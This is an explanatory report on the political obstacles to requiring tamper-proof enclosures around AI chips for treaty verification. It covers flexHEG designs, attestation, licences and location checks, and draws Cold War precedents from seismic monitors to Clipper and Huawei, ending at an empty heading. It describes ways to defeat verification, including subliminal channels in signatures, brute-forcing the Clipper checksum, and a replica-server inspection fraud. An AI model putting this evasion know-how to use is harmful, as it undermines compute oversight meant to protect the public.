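# Political obstacles to governing AI hardware through enclosures and security boundaries

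## What a hardware enclosure is and what a mandate would ask people to accept

In AI governance, a hardware enclosure is a physical casing or guarded space around the computers that train and run AI models. It may surround one chip, a rack or a whole building, and it blocks tampering or makes it visible. The security boundary is the physical or digital line where someone controls or records everything that enters or leaves. Researchers have proposed enclosures to let a company or state show that it follows a rule about AI, such as a cap on the computation used for any one model, while keeping the model and its data private. They call the party that shows compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both. No state has yet required a full enclosure around AI hardware.

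### Why chips

Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across a border, while a chip sits in one place and its owner can deny others the use of it (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). AI chips are also "physical, countable" and come from very few firms, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues). According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories need. A rule about these chips would not affect most electronics, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

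AI chips can be counted, but no one has yet accounted for all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Epoch AI has also identified specific buildings that house chips, but it searched only for large sites, and those buildings hold only 15% of the stock. A mandate could track new chips from the factory without much trouble, but the locations of millions of existing chips are uncertain, and enclosures could not govern those chips until someone put them inside.

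The proposals wrap the chip in other hardware because the chip itself is hard to verify. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image one without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. A government that buys foreign chips can cut up a sample and still not know whether the rest match it. The proposals therefore treat the AI chip as a black box and place trust in simpler parts around it, which engineers from both sides can examine.

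### Inside one enclosure

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* from an idea of their co-author David Dalrymple. An ordinary AI chip with its memory does the heavy arithmetic. The guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor beside the chip, has a published design that anyone may audit. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, which can therefore count operations, record them or stop them. It also encrypts all outgoing data.

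Encryption uses some of a chip's computing capacity, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much for Nvidia's H100. Encrypting one byte takes roughly 75 operations. The chip's fast links to neighbouring chips carry 900 billion bytes a second, so encrypting that traffic would take about 3% of the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Traffic between the chip and its memory is more than three times heavier, and encrypting that as well would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the casing.

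The casing has to detect drilling. One method is to run a mesh of fine conductors through the wall and continuously measure its electrical resistance, which changes when somebody cuts a strand. A battery powers the sensors if the main supply fails. Cooling complicates the design, because a current AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air or coolant has to cross the wall without leaving an opening for tools. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest American rating for this kind of protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Petrie and Aarne nonetheless think a nation-state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

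The system outputs a signed report, or receipt. Suppose three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to training a model. Each device's guarantee processor signs its own figure and passes it on within the system, and another guarantee processor adds the figures up. The Verifier receives a receipt showing only that training took fewer than L operations, where L is the agreed limit. The exact total, the data and the model's design stay private.

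A receipt is of little use unless the Verifier knows that a genuine device running the right software signed it. Remote attestation establishes this, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the steps. The Verifier sends a fresh random number. The device computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, attaches the number, and signs both with a secret key in its hardware. The Verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches approved software, and that the number is the one it just sent. The last check prevents the Prover from replaying an old report. The process depends on trusting the manufacturer, because a company or spy agency with a copy of the secret key could sign anything.

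Confidential computing builds on attestation to shut out even the machine's operator. The machine encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, so a customer can run a model in someone else's data centre without showing it to the owner. Early in 2025, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server. On the company's newer Blackwell chips, it also covers the links between several chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Some of what an enclosure needs is therefore already on sale, but physical protection is missing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that such systems defend against hostile software, and that customers must trust the cloud company to keep people with probes away from the hardware. Under a treaty, the Verifier has reason to doubt the people running the data centre,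 which is the argument for adding a physical casing.

### Seals that show and seals that act

A tamper-evident casing leaves a visible trace when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough for verification, because the Verifier needs to know only that nobody could have opened a large number of devices unnoticed. Seals and round-the-clock cameras, like those inspectors use for nuclear material, would provide much of that assurance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, defends the same standard by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect diversion rather than make it impossible.

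The argument assumes that the Prover minds being caught. A government that has decided to leave an agreement can openly break every seal and go on using the chips. Enforcing a promise about future use therefore requires a tamper-responding casing, which acts before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor. Erasing the secret keys stops the intruder from forging receipts but may leave a working chip, so the device must also destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with charged capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, which a third party could add to existing products, or with microscopic antifuses, which the designer would have to build in from the start.

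Another means of enforcement is a hardware licence, a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down. Licences expire because the owner controls which messages reach the machine and could block an order to stop, but can't prevent the issuer from withholding a renewal. Whoever issues the licences can therefore shut off or slow down the chip remotely.

Petrie and colleagues argue that devices configured only for verification would give states no coercive power they lack today. This holds only as long as that configuration doesn't change. The guarantee processor accepts software updates, and according to the same report, early versions probably could not limit what later updates contain. A buyer who accepts a monitoring device would want to know who can sign an update that turns it into a control device, and whether the owner may refuse that update.

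### How location verification works

A check on a chip's location, often discussed alongside enclosures, needs much less hardware. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge was sent puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can only make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply. Several servers together narrow the area, usually to about the size of a country. Ansari reports an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

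Location checks again depend on keeping the chip's key secret. If a smuggler copies the key out of the chip, another machine near the server can answer in its place while the chip works far away. A good enclosure prevents this, and a very good one might make location checks unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that if a flexHEG were strong enough to enforce its rules anywhere, nobody would need to know where it was.

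### From a chip to a building

A casing around one chip is the hardest to attack, since an intruder would probably need laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam. It also supports the narrowest claim, because an individual chip helping to train a dangerous model does the same matrix multiplications as any other chip. The Verifier therefore has to combine receipts from thousands of devices to learn much from them.

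Harack and colleagues see more promise in the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that train or run a model together. Nvidia already sells a rack of 72 chips. A gateway machine at the pod's edge could record what goes in and out without recording the enormous traffic between the chips inside. The Verifier could then check claims about whole training steps or about exchanges with users. The drawback is that AI chips fail often, and an operator who opens a pod to replace one may need an inspector present.

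The same group sketches a data centre in a shipping container for armed forces, which cannot reveal where their computers are. Both sides inspect the hardware and seal it. The owner then moves the container wherever it likes and relays the container's reports through its own network, so the Verifier would know what the machines were doing but not where they were. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, and a fault inside could mean bringing the container back for another inspection.

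Only an enclosure around the whole data centre lets a Verifier draw conclusions about everything in it. Inspectors can compare the hardware with the plans, watch the doors and check that every cable out passes through a monitored point. These checks allow what Petrie and colleagues describe as compute accounting. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in thirty days, more than twice the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If receipts for permitted jobs and idle time add up to the full 2.6 × 10²⁵, the building had no capacity left for a secret training run. If 10²⁵ is missing, the Prover would have to explain the gap. The total would not include a second building that the Verifier didn't know about.

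Large enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit a particular chip. But an intruder who breaks through the wall of one gains access to every chip inside.

### One imagined mandate

Suppose two rival states agree that every advanced AI chip must run in a sealed pod, that the pod must report the computation used for each large model, and that the chips must stop working if their licence lapses.

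A mandate would affect the chip designer first. Manufacturers sign the low-level software on their chips, so changing it requires their help, and a rival state may want its own engineers to watch the design and fabrication. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" from firms and their home governments, since the lead of a company like Nvidia or TSMC rests partly on trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the parts to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take about three to four more to displace the old ones in frontier work. Parts that others could fit to existing machines would shorten the wait but leave the designer with less say. In return for accepting a mandate, the company might win customers, because a government that can monitor chips abroad has less reason to ban their export. O'Gara and colleagues raise this possibility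 but concede that officials would need extremely high confidence before rolling back export controls.

The cloud operator pays for the casings, the spare capacity and the hours when a pod sits idle waiting for an inspector. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the industry would tolerate an extra 1–2% on top of normal costs, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% if top leaders are committed. Nobody has measured how much a real enclosure would add to costs. The operator also bears the risk of false alarms, which could destroy working hardware if the enclosure is designed to respond to tampering.

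How much an AI developer would have to disclose depends partly on how precisely the rule is stated. A guarantee processor can add up operations and keep the details private, but it cannot check whether a model is "safe" until someone defines the word exactly enough to compute. Until then, a person may have to read the detailed logs. The developer would also need continuing permission to operate. Besides the licence, Petrie and colleagues imagine a software update every three months, without which the chip would stop working.

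The host state, where the data centre stands, declares its sites and admits foreign inspectors, though it may have military or intelligence work running on similar machines nearby. If the licences come from abroad, it also accepts that an outside body can halt computers on its soil. Ansari judges that the main objection to remote disablement is political and that the engineering matters less. The rival state gets the assurance it wanted but takes on the same duties at home, perhaps with chips that its competitor designed and that it cannot fully inspect. It must also convince the other side that it keeps no chips outside the seals, which is much harder than showing what the sealed chips do.

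The inspector must check the hardware thoroughly without seeing any of the work done on it. Even the hardware check can go wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that nonworking replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers already smuggled to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A nonworking replica cannot sign a challenge, but the real chip still could from its new location, so the inspector would need the seal, the signature and the location to agree.

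All of this is hypothetical. Ansari lists guarantee-processor designs among the mechanisms that still need research and development. The Chip Security Act, an American anti-smuggling bill, would not require a sealed casing, and officials could accept audits or location signals instead. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) described the bill in November as still under negotiation.

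Better engineering would not answer all the objections that these six parties would raise. Some objections concern secrets that the seal, the report or the visit would expose about a chip, a model or a military site. Others come from self-interest, since a firm that loses sales or a state that loses the use of its own machines may refuse a device even if it leaks nothing. The rest concern which institutions would hold the keys, employ the inspectors and rule on what happened when a seal is found broken and the owner blames a careless technician.

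## Before AI: sealed monitors, factory inspections and government-held keys

Negotiators faced most of these objections decades before AI chips existed. In 1962 the Soviet Union offered to allow sealed instruments on its territory to detect secret nuclear tests, and negotiators were soon arguing over who would inspect the instruments.

### The black boxes of 1962

By then the Americans and the Soviets agreed that each could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from a distance. Underground tests were harder, because a small explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy on the way. In September, scientists at a Pugwash arms control conference in London discussed unmanned seismic stations, which people called black boxes, as a way to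 resolve the dispute. The following March, the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, described the plan, which was to put sealed recorders in areas with many earthquakes and have outsiders control the equipment and the data.

In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev accepted the idea within weeks. He offered two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power, with others near the borders, and called the arrangement "mechanical control without men." In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied that his scientists would need many more stations and a modest number of visits.

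In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that 100 well-placed stations would cut the number of unidentified Soviet tremors above magnitude 4.0 from about 75 a year to perhaps 20. Six or ten stations would give about half that improvement. But more stations would not identify the last 20, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites.

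Wiesner also thought somebody would have to inspect the boxes. Engineers could almost certainly make a tamper-proof device, but Soviet technicians who installed it unsupervised could distort its signals so that an explosion looked like an earthquake. Opponents of a treaty would surely point this out. Full inspection of 100 stations would give inspectors more access to the Soviet Union than the visits already under discussion, though only at places the Soviets had picked.

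Spot checks would be cheaper. If the Soviets rigged one station in ten, each random check would have a 10% chance of catching the fraud, and ten checks in the first year would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Wiesner still advised Kennedy not to propose the stations, but to accept them if the Soviets allowed inspection of the equipment.

The two sides then argued about where to put the stations. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that the three sites the Soviets offered lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. He asked for stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, which observers would check from time to time with portable seismometers. Khrushchev agreed to move two. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that at talks in January 1963 the Soviet negotiator Semyon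 Tsarapkin named three sites he wanted in the United States. They were near Augusta, near Santa Fe and Albuquerque, and between Spokane and "Richmond", presumably Richland. He said Soviet scientists had considered the country's seismic zones. Those areas also contain or adjoin the Savannah River plant, the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, and the Hanford plutonium works.

By this time the main dispute was over how many visits to allow each year. The Soviets would accept no more than three. The Americans had reduced their demand from 12–20 to 8–10, and later to seven. William Foster, their chief negotiator, explained that with three visits his side would have to save one until almost the end of the year, leaving only two to use before then. The two sides also disagreed about what each had offered. A Soviet minister said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had accepted three stations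 and three visits, but Dean denied this in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963).

In a later memorandum, Wiesner told Kennedy that he could accept the three stations on offer instead of the seven he wanted, or drop them altogether, because they added little and complicated the system. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. The dispute over the number of inspections did more than the stations to defeat the wider ban, but the stations had failed in their one political purpose of making inspections unnecessary.

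### Data that the host can read but not forge

American engineers kept working on the idea, and during new test-ban talks in the late 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, built an unattended seismic station in less than 18 months. Such a station serves two parties who distrust each other. The monitor, or Verifier, must know that nobody has altered the data, and the host, or Prover, must know that the station is sending nothing else. With ordinary encryption, the host cannot check what is being sent unless it has the secret key, and with that key it could also forge the data.

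The Sandia mathematician Gustavus Simmons called his solution authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes it with two related keys, *e* for encrypting and *d* for decrypting. Nobody can work out *e* from *d*.

1. The sealed station uses *e*, which the host never sees. The host and the monitor both hold *d*.
2. The station takes a reading, say a 48-bit number, and adds sixteen zeros that both sides expect.
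3. It encrypts the resulting 64-bit block with *e* and passes it to the host.
4. The host decrypts the block. If it finds only the reading and the zeros, it forwards the encrypted version.
5. The monitor decrypts the same block and looks for the zeros. A block that the host has altered decrypts to what are in effect random digits, which end in sixteen zeros only once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases.

Sixteen zeros would be too few in practice, because a host that holds *d* could try random blocks on its own computer until one passed. The reading inside that block would be nonsense, however.

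Simmons also found a way to cheat the host. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and blocks made with either one decrypt to the same correct reading. The station uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the block, sees the reading it expected and lets it through. The monitor knows both keys, so it can encrypt the reading with each and see which result matches the block. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

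Digital signatures can hide much more. In a scheme by Taher Elgamal, the signer picks a new random number *r* for each signature. A cheating signer can use a secret message in place of *r*. Anyone who knows the signer's secret key *u* can then recover the message as (*m* − *ux*)/*y* modulo *p* − 1, where *m* is the open message, *x* and *y* are the two parts of the signature and *p* is a public prime number. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. The signature looks normal to everyone else, so a host that reads every message leaving its territory still can't be sure that none of them carries a hidden one.

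Neutral states also needed to be able to trust the data. If the monitor knows the station's encryption key, it can forge evidence of a violation, and a neutral state could not tell who was lying. In his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons described a scheme in which each party adds its own authentication to the same data. Each party then has to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge a record undetected unless all of them collude. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed the instrument worked and addressed only tampering with its data, so the scheme would not catch Wiesner's technician, who rigs the instrument during installation.

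Later designers kept the basic idea. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for the international network that now monitors for nuclear tests. In *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, engineers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a "Red Box" for monitoring warheads. It signs the data, which the host then reviews before passing them on.

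### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 brought foreign inspectors to the gate of a working missile factory. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in the Urals had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

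*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the solution. Up to 30 Americans could watch the gates of the Soviet plant and patrol its perimeter around the clock for as long as 13 years, but they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile and image its contents. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside. Soviet negotiators had proposed the imaging. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah.

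Both governments knew that inspectors might learn unrelated secrets. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported that each had decided the benefits outweighed the risk, and that neither wanted to give its own conservatives an argument by raising the subject. American companies seem to have had little say. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, Secretary of State George Shultz would not name the American plants until officials had notified the companies and their members of Congress.

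The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, gave the host some protection by letting it keep out any equipment that could do more than the treaty's inspections required. If the inspectors could not persuade their escorts to allow an item, it went back to the aeroplane or into a locked store. The inspectors carried their equipment in containers with their own locks and seals.

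According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet officials also had to approve the technical documents for CargoScan, the American X-ray machine, and later the equipment and operating procedures. They could therefore delay the first scan for as long as they had objections. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that his hosts worried about how the X-rays would affect the solid fuel and what they might reveal about the missile's design. Both sides also faced domestic pressure. Senator Jesse Helms was using the delay to argue that nobody could verify the treaty, while the Soviet Defence Ministry was threatening to fine the factory for late deliveries.

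On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park it in a heated building, where they watched it together for eight days while diplomats talked. On 9 March the plant's officials said they were taking it away. The American commander, Roy Peterson, protested that they had denied his government a treaty right, ordered photographs and asked the officials to open the canister. They opened it, and inspectors with flashlights counted three stages, which identified the missile as an SS-25. Two more missiles left the plant that day without being scanned.

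Secretary of State James Baker protested formally, and both governments sent experts to the plant. After five days they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the 1989 agreement allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Scanning began before the end of the month. The treaty gave the inspectors an alternative when the machine was unavailable, which probably helped the two governments treat the episode as an "ambiguity" instead of a violation.

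### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

Verification could not work this way for chemical and biological weapons. According to *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021), remote sensing could not reveal them, and inspecting laboratories required cooperation that East and West lacked early in the Cold War. The 1972 biological weapons treaty contained no means of verification, and some countries delayed joining for that reason, according to *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (Hunger and Zmorzynska, 2011).

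Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit private companies. The rules for surprise inspections allow managed access, which means the host may limit what inspectors see as long as it tries to settle their doubts another way. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. They may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all.

The American chemical industry helped to shape these rules, hosted a trial inspection and then lobbied for the treaty, partly for commercial reasons. Members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that the industry could lose about $600 million in exports a year. In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, on the condition that no inspector's samples leave the country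 for analysis. Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a similar protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug industry opposed routine visits because a production strain or fermentation recipe may account for most of a product's value, and a visitor can carry a microbe out on their clothing. In July 2001 the American envoy Donald Mahley rejected the draft, citing risks to confidential business information and national security. He also argued that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats.

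The chemical industry's support made a difference in the Senate, where companies could answer the complaint that inspections would hurt business. The drug industry's opposition explains less about what happened in 2001. European governments had large drug companies to protect too, and they supported the protocol. The draft also included managed access, which would have given drug companies much the same protection that chemical companies had accepted.

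The American government had secrets too. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Mahley's doubt about catching cheats was also serious, because a small vial of bacteria can be grown into a weapon in ordinary equipment, whereas a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of material. Protecting trade secrets was one of Washington's reasons for refusing, but it would probably have refused anyway.

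### Clipper and the escrowed key

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen if they had legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. The National Security Agency designed and classified the encryption method, and a tamper-resistant casing kept users from copying the method and using it without the escrow.

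Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split that key into two strings of bits that reproduced it when combined bit by bit. One half went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury, and neither half revealed anything alone. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted a short field containing the serial number, the key for that call encrypted under the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. An investigator with a wiretap order could read the serial number, collect both halves and unlock the call. The receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was right.

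Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could feed random fields to a chip until one passed the checksum, which took 65,536 tries on average and less than an hour. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not decrypt it with the escrowed keys. Simmons's sixteen zeros have the same weakness, because anyone who can test guesses in private will eventually find one that passes.

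Clipper was already in trouble by then. Both key holders belonged to the executive branch of one government, and in a *Time*/CNN poll 80% of Americans opposed the chip once they heard what it did. The administration let five outside cryptographers examine its secret encryption method, and they found no weakness, but buyers could not check for themselves. American companies saw no reason why foreign customers would pay for a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. The standard was also voluntary, and good encryption software was already free. Government agencies were the main customers, and by 1996 officials had moved on to other escrow plans.

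### Reading Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. British telephone companies were buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and read the company's source code. A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. In response, the government set up an Oversight Board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

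The centre found many faults. In 2019 the board reported that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, some of them old and insecure. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not blame the Chinese state. The board's more basic concern was that the centre could not show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Source code has to be built into a program before it can run, and Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same program from the same source.

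In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited share of its new mobile networks. In May the United States stopped Huawei from buying chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and that they could no longer promise to manage the risk. In July the British government banned new purchases of Huawei equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

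### Where the comparisons with AI chips hold

Wiesner's difficulty applies almost unchanged to guarantee processors. The Prover's own staff would install and repair them, so the Verifier would have to inspect that work or take samples. Sampling is harder when the fraud is a small part of a large stock. If a Prover rigged ten pods out of 10,000, ten random checks would find one only about 1% of the time, and the Verifier would need around a thousand checks for the two-in-three chance that Wiesner calculated.

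The comparison is weaker on secrecy. Simmons could let everyone read the whole seismic record because it contains little that an honest host would want to hide. The traffic in an AI data centre, however, includes the model and its users' data. His scheme is better suited to the short receipts that an enclosure sends out, which the Prover could read before releasing them. The Prover would still have to worry about a subliminal channel, in which the signatures themselves carry hidden data. If each signature hid 256 bits, the receipts would leak a large model far too slowly to matter, but a single receipt could reveal an encryption key.

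Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a case in which new ways of verifying missiles widened what governments could agree on. The treaty is also an encouraging precedent for monitoring the boundary of a data centre without inspecting the inside. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for an object of known size, whereas a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one and can't be identified by physical measurements. There may also be no equivalent of opening a missile canister, because an AI company that had to settle a dispute by showing its model or training logs might reveal what the enclosure was built to protect.

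AI looks more like biology than chemistry when it comes to trade secrets, because one copied file can contain most of what a company has spent years making. AI hardware looks easier to count than the equipment in either field, since advanced chips come from only a handful of factories, while fermenters come from many. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) predicts that a state's willingness to accept intrusive checks will depend on how much it distrusts its rivals and how dangerous it thinks AI is. Managed access addresses neither of these factors, though it might persuade a company to let inspectors in. The chemical industry's example suggests that companies will also consider what they would lose by staying out of an inspection regime.

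Opponents of hardware controls compare them to Clipper, as Nvidia has done in arguing against controls built into chips. The comparison fits best where one government holds the keys and expects foreigners to buy the product. But an enclosure that only reports how much computation a chip has done would not unlock anyone's data, and buyers who dislike it can't download a substitute for an advanced AI chip. A mandate could therefore survive the kind of consumer refusal that ended Clipper, although a state that resented it would have a strong reason to build its own chips.

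The Huawei centre is closest to what a country would face if it had to trust AI hardware from a rival. That country's inspectors would need to prove that the machine runs the approved software, and remote attestation does this much better than anything the centre had in 2019. But Britain was a customer looking for security holes and could turn to other suppliers. It had no treaty to enforce and no duty to open its own equipment to China. The centre's work also depended on a supply chain that neither Britain nor Huawei controlled. Inspections of an AI enclosure could be disrupted in the same way, if a new export rule forced a change of parts in a design that inspectors had spent years learning to check.

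## 2022 to 2024: from export controls to the first enclosure proposals

An export rule prompted the first detailed proposals for controlling AI chips through their own hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, the rule also cut China off from foreign suppliers, because all high-end chips have some connection to American technology. The US government could therefore set conditions on almost every sale of an advanced chip, and researchers soon suggested building such conditions into the chips.

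### Smugglers and a question from Washington

Officials enforce such rules partly through a list of restricted buyers, which a smuggler can evade by setting up a shell company. Doing so online costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but investigators may need years to expose the company. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate that over a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since the controls began. Those chips were deliberately weakened models, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many of the best chips got through.

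In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to more countries. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it asked the public for designs that would keep a chip from helping to train a large and dangerous model but leave it useful for smaller jobs. Chips with such a design could then be exempt from the controls. The bureau also asked what these chips would cost and whether anyone would want them.

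Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips. The chips could exchange data with one another at full speed, but data could cross the edge of the group at no more than a billion bytes a second in at least one direction. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a signature made using a secret key stored in a tamper-proof part of the chip.

The slow link matters because chips training one model together have to share their corrections to it at every step. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would produce 200 billion bytes of corrections per step, which would take 200 seconds to leave the group. Over 100,000 steps, the chips would spend about 230 days waiting. The bureau had in effect described a small security boundary whose limits the seller would set.

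### The reports of January 2024

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published an 81-page reply whose subtitle nearly repeats the bureau's question. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper examines which export-control goals such devices could serve and how attackers might defeat them. It discusses two mechanisms, a "fixed set" and offline licensing. The fixed set follows the bureau's example and lets a chip work at full speed only with a limited group of partners. Offline licensing uses hardware licences that expire.

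A fixed set and a licence would give the seller's government very different powers. A manufacturer could choose the members of a fixed set before the sale and have no say over the buyer afterwards. With a licence, somebody has to keep deciding whether the chip may run, for as long as it is in use.

RAND's bargain gave companies a reason to cooperate. If Nvidia built in one of these mechanisms, Washington could let it sell chips that the controls would otherwise block. That reason is weaker if companies can get permission to sell the chips anyway. In January 2026 the Commerce Department formally allowed exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Proposals such as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* still use the idea, and would have exporters report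 regularly on whether their certified chips still met the conditions.

Ten days before the RAND paper, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers had published a broader plan for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes verification, in which a chip's user would prove claims about the chip's work, from operating licences, which the manufacturer or a regulator could withhold from anyone who refused verification or had acquired the chip illegally.

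Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that much of the technology was already in use. iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These products rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who owns the hardware, so they proposed adding protections in stages. Firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip, could carry an early form of licence. Tamper-evident casings would follow in places that inspectors could visit occasionally. Later chips would resist tampering better and so need fewer visits. They estimated that leading firms could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years.

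Their version of the bargain was an "advance export market commitment", modelled on contracts in which governments promise to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to foreign markets if they added certain security features. It might, for example, relax its policy of normally refusing licences for lower-risk Chinese customers. The companies would then pay for the research themselves, hoping to recover lost sales.

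The plan put the United States in charge. The White House would order the work, a federal standards agency would lead it, and diplomats would bring in the few allies that occupy key places in the supply chain. The report treated Chinese companies mainly as customers whose use of the chips Washington might want to limit, although it expressed hope that the same hardware could later help verify international agreements. It also noted that once the features were in the chips, governments could hold them in reserve for a new threat. A foreign buyer might find that alarming, since it would own the chips but not know what might lead Washington to use the features. In 2025, Congress took up a much narrower form of the idea, a bill to track exported chips.

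### How an offline licence works

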